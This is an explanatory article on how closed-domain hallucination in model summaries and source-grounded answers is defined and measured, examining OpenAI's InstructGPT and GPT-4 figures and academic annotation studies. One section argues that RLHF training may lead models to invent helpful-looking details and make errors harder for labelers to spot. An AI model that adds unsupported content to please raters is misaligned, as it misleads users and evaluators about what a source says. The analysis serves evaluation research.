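# Measuring closed-domain hallucination in summarization and input-grounded question answering

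## What counts as made-up information when a source is given

A hallucination is made-up content in the output of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. People often paste in a news article and ask for a summary, or upload a contract and ask how long the notice period is. The answer should rest on the supplied text, called the *source*, and a reader can in principle check every statement against it. A *closed-domain hallucination* is information in the output that the source does not support. An *open-domain hallucination* is a false claim about the world that a model makes without reference to any supplied text, such as a wrong answer when a user asks for someone's birth date.

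OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes closed-domain from open-domain hallucination, and its example of the closed-domain kind is a summary that includes information absent from the article. The report's definition leaves researchers to decide whether added information that is true counts as a hallucination, how much a summary may infer, and how large a piece of text should get a single label. These decisions can change a reported hallucination rate by a factor of two or more.

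### Faithful to the source, true of the world

An output is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it. It is *factual* if its claims are true of the world, whatever the source contains. The two properties often go together, which makes them easy to confuse. A short invented article pulls them apart:

> Strong winds closed the Eiffel Tower on Monday. The tower, which opened in 1899, stands beside the Seine. A falling sign hurt two visitors, who left hospital the same evening. The operator expects to reopen the tower on Wednesday.

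Suppose the source is accurate except for the year the tower opened, which was actually 1889. A model then writes a five-sentence summary.

| Summary sentence | Relation to the article | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong winds closed the Eiffel Tower on Monday. | Supported | Yes |
| The tower opened in 1899. | Supported | No |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. | Unsupported | Yes |
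| The tower is the tallest structure in Europe. | Unsupported | No |
| The operator expects to reopen the tower on Friday. | Contradicted | No |

The sentence with the year 1899 is faithful because it matches the article, even though the year is wrong. The sentence about Eiffel's company is correct, but it is a closed-domain hallucination because nothing in the article supports it. If the model had corrected the year to 1889, the sentence would have been true but would have contradicted the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. If a passage claims that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination in a summary of that passage.

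The same answer can therefore count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that every definition needs a *reference world*, which determines what counts as true for the task, and a rule for which information to follow when sources conflict. In closed-domain work, the reference world is the source, which takes precedence over any conflicting information.

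*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distinction between two types of unsupported claims. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts or distorts the source, often by recombining its own words, as in the sentence about Friday. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as in the sentences about Eiffel's company and the tallest structure. A judge can refute "Friday" with one line of the article, but has to read the whole article to establish that it doesn't mention the builder.

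The more abstract definitions can miss extrinsic claims. Liu and colleagues classify each claim in an output as true, false or unknown relative to the reference world, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. An extrinsic addition would normally be unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination. Their worked example of a news summary avoids this problem by assuming that the article is a complete and authoritative account of the events. In the closed-domain definition, the instruction to use only the source has the same effect. Without it, a true sentence about the tower's builder would not count as an error.

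*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a practical test for faithfulness. A sentence passes if an ordinary hearer would affirm it with "According to the source" added to the front. "According to the article, the tower opened in 1899" passes, but "According to the article, Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower" does not. The test deliberately ignores the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues think should be measured separately. A more formal version uses *entailment*. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true, so a summary is faithful when the source entails each of its claims.

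### The disputed cases

The five sentences above are easy to classify by entailment. For many sentences in real summaries, though, the entailment test gives no clear result, or one that some readers find too harsh.

A summary can state a connection that its source doesn't, such as "The wind brought down a sign, which hurt two visitors" when the article never links the sign to the wind, though almost any reader would. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) calls this *circumstantial inference*. In one of the paper's dialogues, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and the two argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though no line of the dialogue establishes this. About 38% of the errors in summaries by the two language models studied were of this kind, compared with 1% for BART,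 an older and smaller summarization model.

Ramprasad and colleagues think such guesses can be reasonable in casual conversation, since speakers leave out what they both already know. But some guesses have less support than they seem to. In another of their examples, a summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, apparently because Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", which people also call their partners. They also point out that inferring a family tie is much less serious than inferring from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

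A ban on all inference would not work either. Rashkin and colleagues constructed several hard cases, including the sentence that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth and the release date, so the reader has to subtract. Another source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the sentence to judge gives the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes, which is the correct sum. A defensible rule is to accept what must be true if the source is true, and reject what is merely likely. Under that rule, Harrison's age is faithful and "their son" is not.

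Besides arithmetic, the film example requires knowing that those three films make up the trilogy. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about this sort of background knowledge. In one of its examples, the source article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will find the summary's claim fully supported, while other readers will find no Masters win in the source.

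Their remedy is a separate label. Write D for the source, E for knowledge of the world and s for a sentence of the summary. Leaving aside sentences with no factual content, the scheme has four basic outcomes:

- *Supported*: D entails s. The support is explicit if every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D, and implicit otherwise.
- *Contradicting*: D entails that s is false.
- *Out-dependent*: D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
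- *Fabricated*: D does not contradict s, and D and E together still do not entail it.

A sentence is *ambiguous* if it has two readings that would receive different labels. The scheme assumes that D and E never conflict, so it doesn't account for a source that contains a mistake, such as the year 1899. Otherwise it covers the possible cases well, and its results show how large the disputed area is. Two annotators applied it to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by a range of models. About 15% of the sentences were contradicting or fabricated, and another 9% were out-dependent.

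Whether an out-dependent sentence is a fault depends on what the summary is for. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) argues that many true additions help the reader. In its example, the source has only "Mr Juncker" and the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps a reader who does not know the name. But models that add true details also add false ones. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, and found 441 that were unsupported but true and 421 that were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. About half of the unsupported details were therefore true, but a reader could not tell which ones from the summary alone. Newer models may be right more often, but a user who has asked for the contents of a document still cannot see which details came from it.

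Researchers still have no agreed way to classify true information that a summary adds to its source. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues noted disagreement over whether to tolerate such additions, and the labels for them have multiplied since. In a summary of the article above, the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would be a factual hallucination for Cao and colleagues and out-dependent for Ding and colleagues. Bao and colleagues would call it *benign*, their label for a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports and that a reader would accept. Under the plain definition of closed-domain hallucination, it counts as a hallucination. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes such sentences.

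Every summary rewords its source, and rewording can strengthen a claim. The article about the tower includes the sentence "The operator expects to reopen the tower on Wednesday", which a summary might reword as "The tower will reopen on Wednesday." Every topic in the new sentence comes from the source, but the sentence leaves out the uncertainty.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether ten models broadened the conclusions of scientific texts in 4,900 summaries. They looked for shifts from a limited group to a whole category, from past to present tense, and from a description to a recommendation. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one type of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. The summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase"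 them, which presents one trial's result as a general fact about coffee. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models did so in at most 20%.

These figures are based on grammatical form, and not every change of tense misleads readers. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the broader claims went beyond the original text, not whether the evidence warranted them. The figures therefore probably overstate the number of false statements, but they are a fair measure of departure from the source, because a strong claim entails a weaker one but not the reverse. Ding and colleagues apply this asymmetry in their instructions to language models acting as judges. A sentence may be weaker or less certain than the source, but if any part of it is stronger or more certain, the judge should consider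 the label "fabricated". They still needed a separate convention for quotations. If the source attributes a statement to a named speaker, the summary may repeat it as plain fact, but if the speaker is anonymous, the summary has to keep the uncertainty. Another team could reasonably have required the attribution in both cases.

Unlike the other errors, omission can mislead without adding anything. "A falling sign hurt two visitors" is faithful to the tower article, but a reader who isn't told that both left hospital the same evening will imagine worse injuries. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied how summaries can mislead even when they contain only sentences or parts of sentences copied from the source. They collected 1,600 of these summaries from 16 systems and asked people to look for five kinds of fault. About 30% of the summaries had at least one.

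Some of the faults were false connections, which are hallucinations by any definition. For example, an article about Mount Everest said that most climbers fail to reach the top, then that climbers leave their trash behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans a clean-up. One system copied only the first and last points, which implies that the team is going because climbers fail. But only about 5% of the summaries contained wrong connections or pronouns that referred to the wrong thing. Much more often, a pronoun or linking word had lost what it referred to, so the reader had to guess. Another 4.9% of the summaries had none of these faults and were entailed by the source, but still misled readers by selecting content in a biased way or giving a wrong impression.

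A count of closed-domain hallucinations rightly excludes that last group, because the definition concerns only what the output contains. A summary with no hallucinations may still represent its source poorly, so completeness and balance need a separate measure.

### Units of judgment and the strict rule

Annotators also need to know what to attach a label to. This *unit of judgment* can be the whole output, a sentence, a single claim or a span of words. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's contract labelers gave one yes-or-no answer for each output. Ding and colleagues labeled sentences, and Bao and colleagues asked annotators to mark the exact words at fault.

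Scoring smaller units shows more precisely where an error is, but it also changes the error rate measured on the same text. Suppose a model writes five-sentence summaries and gets exactly one sentence wrong in each. Its error rate is 100% by summary and 20% by sentence. If each sentence makes two claims and the bad sentence gets only one of them wrong, the rate by claim is 10%.

Most researchers combine judgments of small units using the *strict rule*, under which one unsupported unit makes the whole output unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) expresses this rule as a minimum. Each sentence gets a 1 if it is faithful and a 0 if it is not, and the summary's label is the lowest of these values. A three-sentence summary with values of 1, 0 and 1 is therefore labeled 0, even though the average, 0.67, would suggest a mostly faithful summary. Bao and colleagues apply the same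 idea to graded labels, so the worst span determines the summary's label.

The rule suits a reader who will rely on every line. It has a side effect that is easy to overlook: longer outputs fail more often, even if the model is no more careless per sentence. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being unsupported, independently of the others, then the chance that a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one unsupported sentence is

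1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5%, a five-sentence summary has a 23% chance of failing (1 − 0.95⁵), and a ten-sentence summary has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Summary lengths differ this much between real test collections. Across the four that Zhang, Feng and Zhou examined, the average ranges from about two sentences to between eight and nine. At 5% per sentence, roughly a tenth of the summaries would fail in the collection with the shortest summaries, and a third in the collection with the longest.

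The formula also shows how much the share of unfaithful summaries depends on the disputed cases. Ding and colleagues labeled about 6% of GPT-5's sentences as contradicting or fabricated, and a further 16% as out-dependent or ambiguous. The summaries average about five sentences. Under the strict rule and with independent errors, about 27% of summaries would be unfaithful if only the first group counts, and about 71% if the disputed sentences count too.

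The formula assumes that errors are independent, which gives a higher summary rate than if they clustered. Suppose 5% of sentences are unfaithful and each summary has five sentences. If every sentence in a bad summary were unfaithful, 5% of summaries would contain an error. If no summary had more than one unfaithful sentence, 25% would. Independence gives 23%, close to the upper limit. Ding and colleagues tested whether an unfaithful sentence makes the next one more likely to be unfaithful, and found at most a weak effect. This gives the formula some support, but the test may not be very sensitive, because they pooled models whose rates of unfaithful sentences ranged from 3% to 32%, and the pooling alone should have produced some clustering. The formula is good enough for a rough conversion between sentence rates and summary rates.

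### Measuring agreement between annotators

All these labels come from people, or from automatic systems whose designers check them against people. The usual check on the people is to have two annotators judge the same outputs and see how often they agree. Raw percentages flatter them when most outputs are faithful. Here are the labels that two annotators, A and B, might give to 100 summaries:

| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful |
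|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 86 | 5 |
| A: unfaithful | 5 | 4 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 summaries. But each of them chose "faithful" 91 times, and two people who chose it that often at random would agree on 83.6% of the summaries. Both would choose "faithful" on 0.91 × 0.91, or 82.8%, and both would choose "unfaithful" on 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.8%.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

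κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa here is (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It is this low because the annotators mostly disagreed on the cases that matter for a hallucination rate. The table shows that they agreed on only four of the 14 summaries that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the annotators. If the annotators had agreed on "faithful" for 45 summaries and "unfaithful" for 45, and disagreed on the other 10, five in each direction, they would still have agreed on 90%. Chance agreement would be only 50%, however, and kappa would be 0.80. This makes it hard to compare kappas from collections with very different shares of unfaithful outputs.

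A fairer comparison measures agreement within one collection, with and without the disputed cases. Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also corrects for chance and can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.75 on the labels for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content. Adding a middle category for *questionable* content, which some people would call a hallucination and others would not, lowered it to 0.58. The collection consists of summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so hard cases are more common in it than in ordinary use. Most annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. In the first round, they worked alone and alpha was sometimes as low as 0. They discussed their disagreements in a second round.

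## OpenAI's labelers and the fall from 41% to 21%

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported how often the company's language models made things up when customers supplied a text to work from. Contractors found made-up information in 41% of the outputs from GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020, and in 21% of those from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers presented the drop as evidence that this training had made the model more truthful.

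The fall is too large to be due to chance in which prompts the contractors saw, but it is less clear that InstructGPT had become better at staying within a source. GPT-3 sometimes didn't attempt the task at all, and a simpler training method brought the rate down to about 8%, well below InstructGPT's 21%.

### How OpenAI arrived at the two percentages

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it tends to continue whatever text it receives. When asked to summarize an article, it may write more of the article instead. OpenAI used two methods to change this. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations that people have written. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A separate *reward model* learned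 to predict these rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The test prompts came from customers who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. None of these customers had contributed prompts to the training data. The test set averages 1.8 prompts per customer, so no small group of heavy users dominates it. Using customers' prompts is a strength of the measurement, because most research on faithfulness relies on news articles that academics have collected.

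OpenAI's closed-domain category covers more than summarization and question answering. Labelers marked about 20% of the prompts used to train and check the reward model as closed-domain, but only 8.7% of the prompts asked the model to summarize a text, answer questions about it or extract details from it. More than half of the category must therefore have been other tasks, probably including requests to rewrite a text. If the test set had a similar mix, the 41% is an average over several tasks, not a rate for summaries.

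The sources were also short. Summarization prompts in OpenAI's collection averaged 424 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 300 words for the instruction and the text together.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labeling through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates had to recognize sensitive content, rank outputs much as the researchers did, write good answers to sensitive prompts, and name the groups for which they could identify offensive speech. The screening did not specifically test how well they could check an output against a source.

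For each output, a labeler rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions. One of the 11 yes-or-no fields was "Hallucination". The paper includes a screenshot of the form for a news summary, but "Hallucination" is not among the eight questions visible. OpenAI changed the fields during the project, so labelers may have answered the hallucination question on another version of the form.

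In its written instructions, OpenAI asked labelers for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Under "truthful", it told them that in tasks like summarization an output should use only information from the input and not make up details. Under "helpful", it warned against assuming context beyond what the user had given, "besides things like facts about the world". A labeler who read "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower" in a summary of the tower article could have marked it as a hallucination under the summarization rule, or accepted it because the exception for facts about the world seems to allow it. The 41% and 21% may therefore include true additions, exclude them, or include them for only some labelers.

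Because one answer covered the whole output, both rates follow the strict rule.

The published rates also combine models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ouyang and colleagues pooled them because of the amount of data they had. The rate for the largest InstructGPT model could therefore have been higher or lower than 21%.

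### How much could be chance

Ouyang and colleagues do not give the number of outputs behind the two rates, but their appendix allows an estimate. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and labelers marked 11.8% of them as closed-domain, which makes about 377. Suppose each model's rate rests on one label for each of these prompts. The 95% margin of error for a rate *r* is then

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / 377).

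This gives 41% plus or minus 5 percentage points for GPT-3, and 21% plus or minus 4 for InstructGPT. The difference is 20 points, plus or minus about 6.

The actual number of labels could be larger or smaller. If labelers judged an output from each of the three model sizes for every prompt, there were three times as many labels, although outputs for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If they answered the hallucination question for only some of the prompts, there were fewer. A 20-point difference would exceed its margin of error even with 40 prompts, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

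### How far to trust the labels

A margin of error covers only the luck of which prompts ended up in the test. It assumes that every label is right.

The paper reports that labelers who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare these figures with agreement on which of two summaries is better, so the figures almost certainly measure agreement on preferences. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if there are no ties.

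Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often labelers agreed on the hallucination field. Agreement on preferences can't replace that figure, because two labelers may prefer the same summary even though one of them missed an invented date in it. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, and probably fill in the accompanying yes-or-no fields, so it could not have measured agreement on most of the labels.

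OpenAI knew that contractors' standards could differ from its own. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on an earlier OpenAI summarization model, describes a previous project in which labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. To fix this, the researchers gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and constantly checked the labelers' judgments against their own. By the end, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Ouyang and colleagues also worked closely with their labelers, which is some reason to trust the labelers, but there is no equivalent check on the hallucination field.

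Experiments have found that human judges miss errors. If OpenAI's labelers missed a third of the hallucinations from both models and never wrongly flagged one, the true rates would be about 62% for GPT-3 and 32% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT would still hallucinate about half as often as GPT-3.

The comparison would be less reliable if InstructGPT's errors were harder to spot than GPT-3's, and one sample output in the paper suggests they might have been. The prompt supplies a news passage about unemployment and asks for one positive and one negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article instead of answering, adding new statistics and a quotation from a former Federal Reserve economist that obviously aren't in the passage. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points, one of which described recent job gains as greater than in prior months. The passage reports that the pace of gains had slowed, but a labeler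 has to go back to it to notice the contradiction.

Even the labeler who wrote the example answer for this prompt misstated an earlier figure for jobless claims as 860,000, when the passage gives 866,000.

The halving from 41% to 21% depends on labelers being about equally good at catching both models' hallucinations, which nobody tested. In an invented example where they caught 90% of GPT-3's hallucinations but only 60% of InstructGPT's, the true rates would be 46% and 35%.

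There is also reason to expect RLHF to make errors less visible. The same team of contractors ranked outputs for training and carried out the main evaluation, so training would penalize only the fabricated details that they noticed. The separate group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly, so the model had not merely adapted to one team's tastes. But if both groups missed the same kinds of errors, those errors would not affect either group's preferences.

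### When GPT-3 did not attempt the task

Another sample prompt is a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's demonstration lists nine ingredients, all from the recipe. GPT-3's entire output is an instruction to bake the dish at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. Neither the temperature nor the time is in the recipe, so the output contains made-up information, but GPT-3 was continuing the recipe rather than writing a shopping list.

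InstructGPT also began with the baking instruction. It then produced a proper list and gave amounts for most of the items, including eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. The recipe does not contain these amounts. Both outputs should count as hallucinations on a yes-or-no field, although only InstructGPT had attempted the task.

The paper has a separate field for outputs that fail to follow the instruction, but it doesn't report how often those outputs also counted as hallucinations. If, for example, a quarter of GPT-3's outputs merely continued the source and labelers marked all of these as hallucinations, the share of the remaining outputs with made-up information would be (41 − 25) / 75, or about 21%. The two models would then have hallucinated equally often when they attempted the task, assuming InstructGPT always attempted it.

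The test favored InstructGPT because customers had written most of the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which respond to direct instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this bias for their evaluation as a whole. GPT-3 users usually set up a pattern for the model to continue, for example by placing a few worked examples before the real request. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but to GPT-3 with worked examples in only 71%. The 41% hallucination rate is for plain GPT-3.

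The fall from 41% to 21% reflects both more frequent attempts at the task and greater faithfulness to the source in those attempts, and the two cannot be separated using the published figures. The distinction doesn't matter to a customer who typed in a recipe and wanted a shopping list, because InstructGPT was more useful and invented material less often.

### Did RLHF make hallucination worse?

A comparison between InstructGPT and a model with SFT alone largely avoids this problem, since both had learned to follow instructions. OpenAI published the figures in a blog post on the new models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI set the three kinds of model side by side:

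| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations on customer prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers without a source (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The post gives InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 17.2%, while the paper gives 21%, and neither explains the difference. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions with RLHF, one of which also continued training on ordinary internet text, so the figures may describe different versions.

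According to this table, the training that OpenAI credited with reducing hallucination more than doubled the rate compared with SFT. Again assuming 377 prompts, the 9.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both descriptions of the result are correct as counts, because InstructGPT hallucinated in far fewer outputs than GPT-3 but in more than the SFT model.

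That does not establish that RLHF makes a model less faithful, because the two models also differed in their training before RLHF. The SFT model had gone through the demonstrations 16 times. InstructGPT started from a different copy of GPT-3 that had gone through them only twice, with some internet text mixed in. Less practice at imitating careful human answers could explain part of InstructGPT's higher hallucination rate.

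Length may explain much of the rest, since longer outputs fail more often under the strict rule. By the formula for that rule, a model would go from 7.8% to 17.2% if its outputs became 2.3 times as long and it was no more careless. Neither text gives the length of the outputs that labelers judged, but there are several signs that the SFT model wrote briefly:

- Half of the demonstrations for prompts that contractors had written were no more than 18 tokens long. For customers' prompts, half were no more than 39. The SFT model learned to imitate these.
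- In a separate test for toxic language, the SFT model produced the least toxic text, but labelers liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been giving very short or degenerate replies.
- RLHF had lengthened outputs before. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models learned to write longer summaries, and that length accounted for about a third of the gap in labelers' preferences between RLHF and supervised training.

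Results on TruthfulQA also hint that the SFT model avoided some errors by saying little. With plainly formatted questions, 52% of the largest SFT model's answers were true, but only 27% were both true and informative, so nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. For the largest InstructGPT model, the figures were 71% and 69%. Automatic graders produced these scores, and Ouyang and colleagues note that such graders had overstated the gains from RLHF. The evidence is also indirect because the questions came without a source, but a habit of saying little would lower closed-domain hallucination rates too.

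RLHF may have encouraged invention as well as longer outputs. When labelers ranked outputs for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order. A shopping list with amounts is more helpful than one without, so a labeler ranking outputs for training might well have ranked the zucchini list higher for including them, even though the model had invented them. A labeler in the final evaluation would have marked the same list as a hallucination.

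Changing the instructions this way made the evaluation stricter than the training, which is better than the reverse. But InstructGPT's rate therefore reflects the priorities used in training as well as the method. If the rankings had put faithfulness first, RLHF might have produced a lower rate than SFT.

The earlier experiment by Stiennon and colleagues gives some support to this. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and compared RLHF with supervised training alone. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including accuracy, meaning how far the summary's statements were also in the post. The RLHF models scored higher on every quality, with their biggest lead in coverage of the important points. Their lead on accuracy is the reverse of the order in the 2022 table.

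Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which left RLHF little room to lengthen them. Their labelers compared only summaries, where an invention is plainly a fault, rather than a mixture of stories, emails and shopping lists. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's next summarization project, kept the emphasis on faithfulness to the passage, making it one of three criteria for a good summary. In the InstructGPT instructions, it was one of more than a dozen bullet points.

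The supervised models in the Reddit experiment also learned from worse examples, which were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. People summarizing their own posts can easily add or exaggerate something. In one example, a user going on a first date is "really nervous and excited" and "a bit scared" in the post, but "terrified" in the summary. A model that imitates such summaries will learn to add and exaggerate too. The SFT model of 2022 imitated contractors whom OpenAI had trained and instructed, so RLHF was compared with a more faithful baseline.

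Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of RLHF on faithfulness depends on what the labelers reward and on what the model would have learned without RLHF. The 2022 figures don't test this directly. A direct test would compare SFT and RLHF outputs of matched length on the same sources, with a label for each claim.

### GPT-4's 29 points

OpenAI published its next comparison in 2023, with the release of GPT-4. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to hallucinate less, partly with data from earlier models such as ChatGPT.

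The company did not report the two scores or the number of prompts, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. A 29-point gain could be a fall from 30% to 1%, which would nearly eliminate the problem, or from 60% to 31%, which would only about halve it.

The 29-point gain in the 2023 evaluation does not fit with the earlier fall from 41% to 21%. If the score is the share of outputs without a hallucination, GPT-3.5 must have hallucinated in at least 29% of its outputs to leave room for that gain. InstructGPT, an older model, hallucinated in 21% of its outputs in the paper. Unless GPT-3.5 was less faithful than InstructGPT, the 2023 evaluation must have used harder prompts or stricter judging.

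OpenAI also changed how it judged the outputs, combining human evaluations with automatic ones in which GPT-4 classified outputs without worked examples. GPT-4 was therefore classifying its own outputs as well as those of the competing model, and OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4's classifications matched people's. A 29-point gain is large enough that some real improvement is likely, but OpenAI published even less detail about it than about the 2022 figures.

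The meaning of "hallucination" needs a further check in later OpenAI statements, because the company has also used the word more narrowly. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it for a confident answer that isn't true, which concerns factuality rather than faithfulness.

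## Annotation studies of machine-written summaries

OpenAI's labelers gave one yes-or-no answer about hallucination for each output, and the company did not report how often the labelers agreed. Academic researchers have asked annotators for more detail, such as which words lack support, what kind of error they contain, and whether the added information is true. The researchers have also usually published agreement figures. Most of the systems they studied are obsolete, so the hallucination rates below don't describe current systems. The studies still show how much a rate depends on the annotators, the unit of judgment and the choice of sources.

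### Marking words in one-sentence news summaries

Maynez and colleagues worked with XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary. For each of 500 randomly chosen articles, they gathered four machine-written summaries and the XSum summary, which a BBC journalist had written. Three annotators read each summary next to its article and marked every span that the article did not support. They labeled a span intrinsic if it distorted the article and extrinsic if it added information. All of them had practiced in two pilot rounds and had strict instructions to ignore the quality of the writing.

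A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, a network that can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer built on BERT, a model already trained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
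| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

By this measure the journalists did no better than the machines, because the "summary" in XSum is the sentence that introduced the article and the source is the text that followed it. An opening sentence often gives a full name, a place or a date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. In the sample's article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, the journalist's sentence gives the year of the election, 2016, which does not appear in the rest of the text. Maynez and colleagues presumed that such additions were true and did not check them.

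The four systems were trained on about 204,000 of these pairs, so they learned to include details missing from the source in their summaries. Cao and colleagues later sorted the training pairs and found that roughly 150,000 of the summaries contained names, numbers or similar details missing from the source. They then trained BART on different mixtures of pairs with and without such details. The more pairs with missing details a mixture contained, the fewer true details BART produced, according to an automatic checker they had built.

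The intrinsic column is a better measure of the systems' own errors. The four systems distorted the article in 17% to 20% of their summaries, compared with 7% for the journalists. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, although the article presents him only as Goldsmith's likely rival. Some of the journalists' 7% may be harmless. For example, a journalist who writes "President Obama" goes beyond the text if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two.

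The per-summary rates also don't measure how much of each summary was unsupported. The pointer-generator and the BERT-based system had almost the same extrinsic rate, 63% and 64%. But annotators marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in the pointer-generator's summaries and 9,302 in the BERT-based system's, because the pointer-generator's extrinsic spans were longer.

Agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) between 0.67 and 0.73 on whether a word was faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. However, Cao and colleagues noticed that when a summary missed the point of the article, annotators had often marked all of it, including names that the article did support. Marking extra words raises the rate by making it more likely that all three annotators mark the same word, while requiring them to be unanimous lowers it.

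### Checking whether the additions were true

In a second round, Maynez and colleagues gave annotators access to Wikipedia and Google and asked whether each hallucinated machine summary was true. The annotators judged more than 90% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations untrue. Cao and colleagues also used XSum and found that about half of BART's unsupported details were true.

Part of the gap arises because the two studies judged different units. The first study counted a summary as true only if all three annotators judged the whole summary true, while Cao and colleagues judged each name, date or number separately. Under the first study's rule, a summary with two unsupported details, each as likely to be true as false, would count as true a quarter of the time. But BART's summaries had only slightly more than one unsupported detail on average, so this difference can't explain the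 entire gap.

BART was also a stronger model, pretrained on more text. A model with more knowledge of the world will more often add something true, as the earlier results suggested. All three annotators judged the summary true in about 10% of the BERT-based system's extrinsic cases, against 3% of the pointer-generator's.

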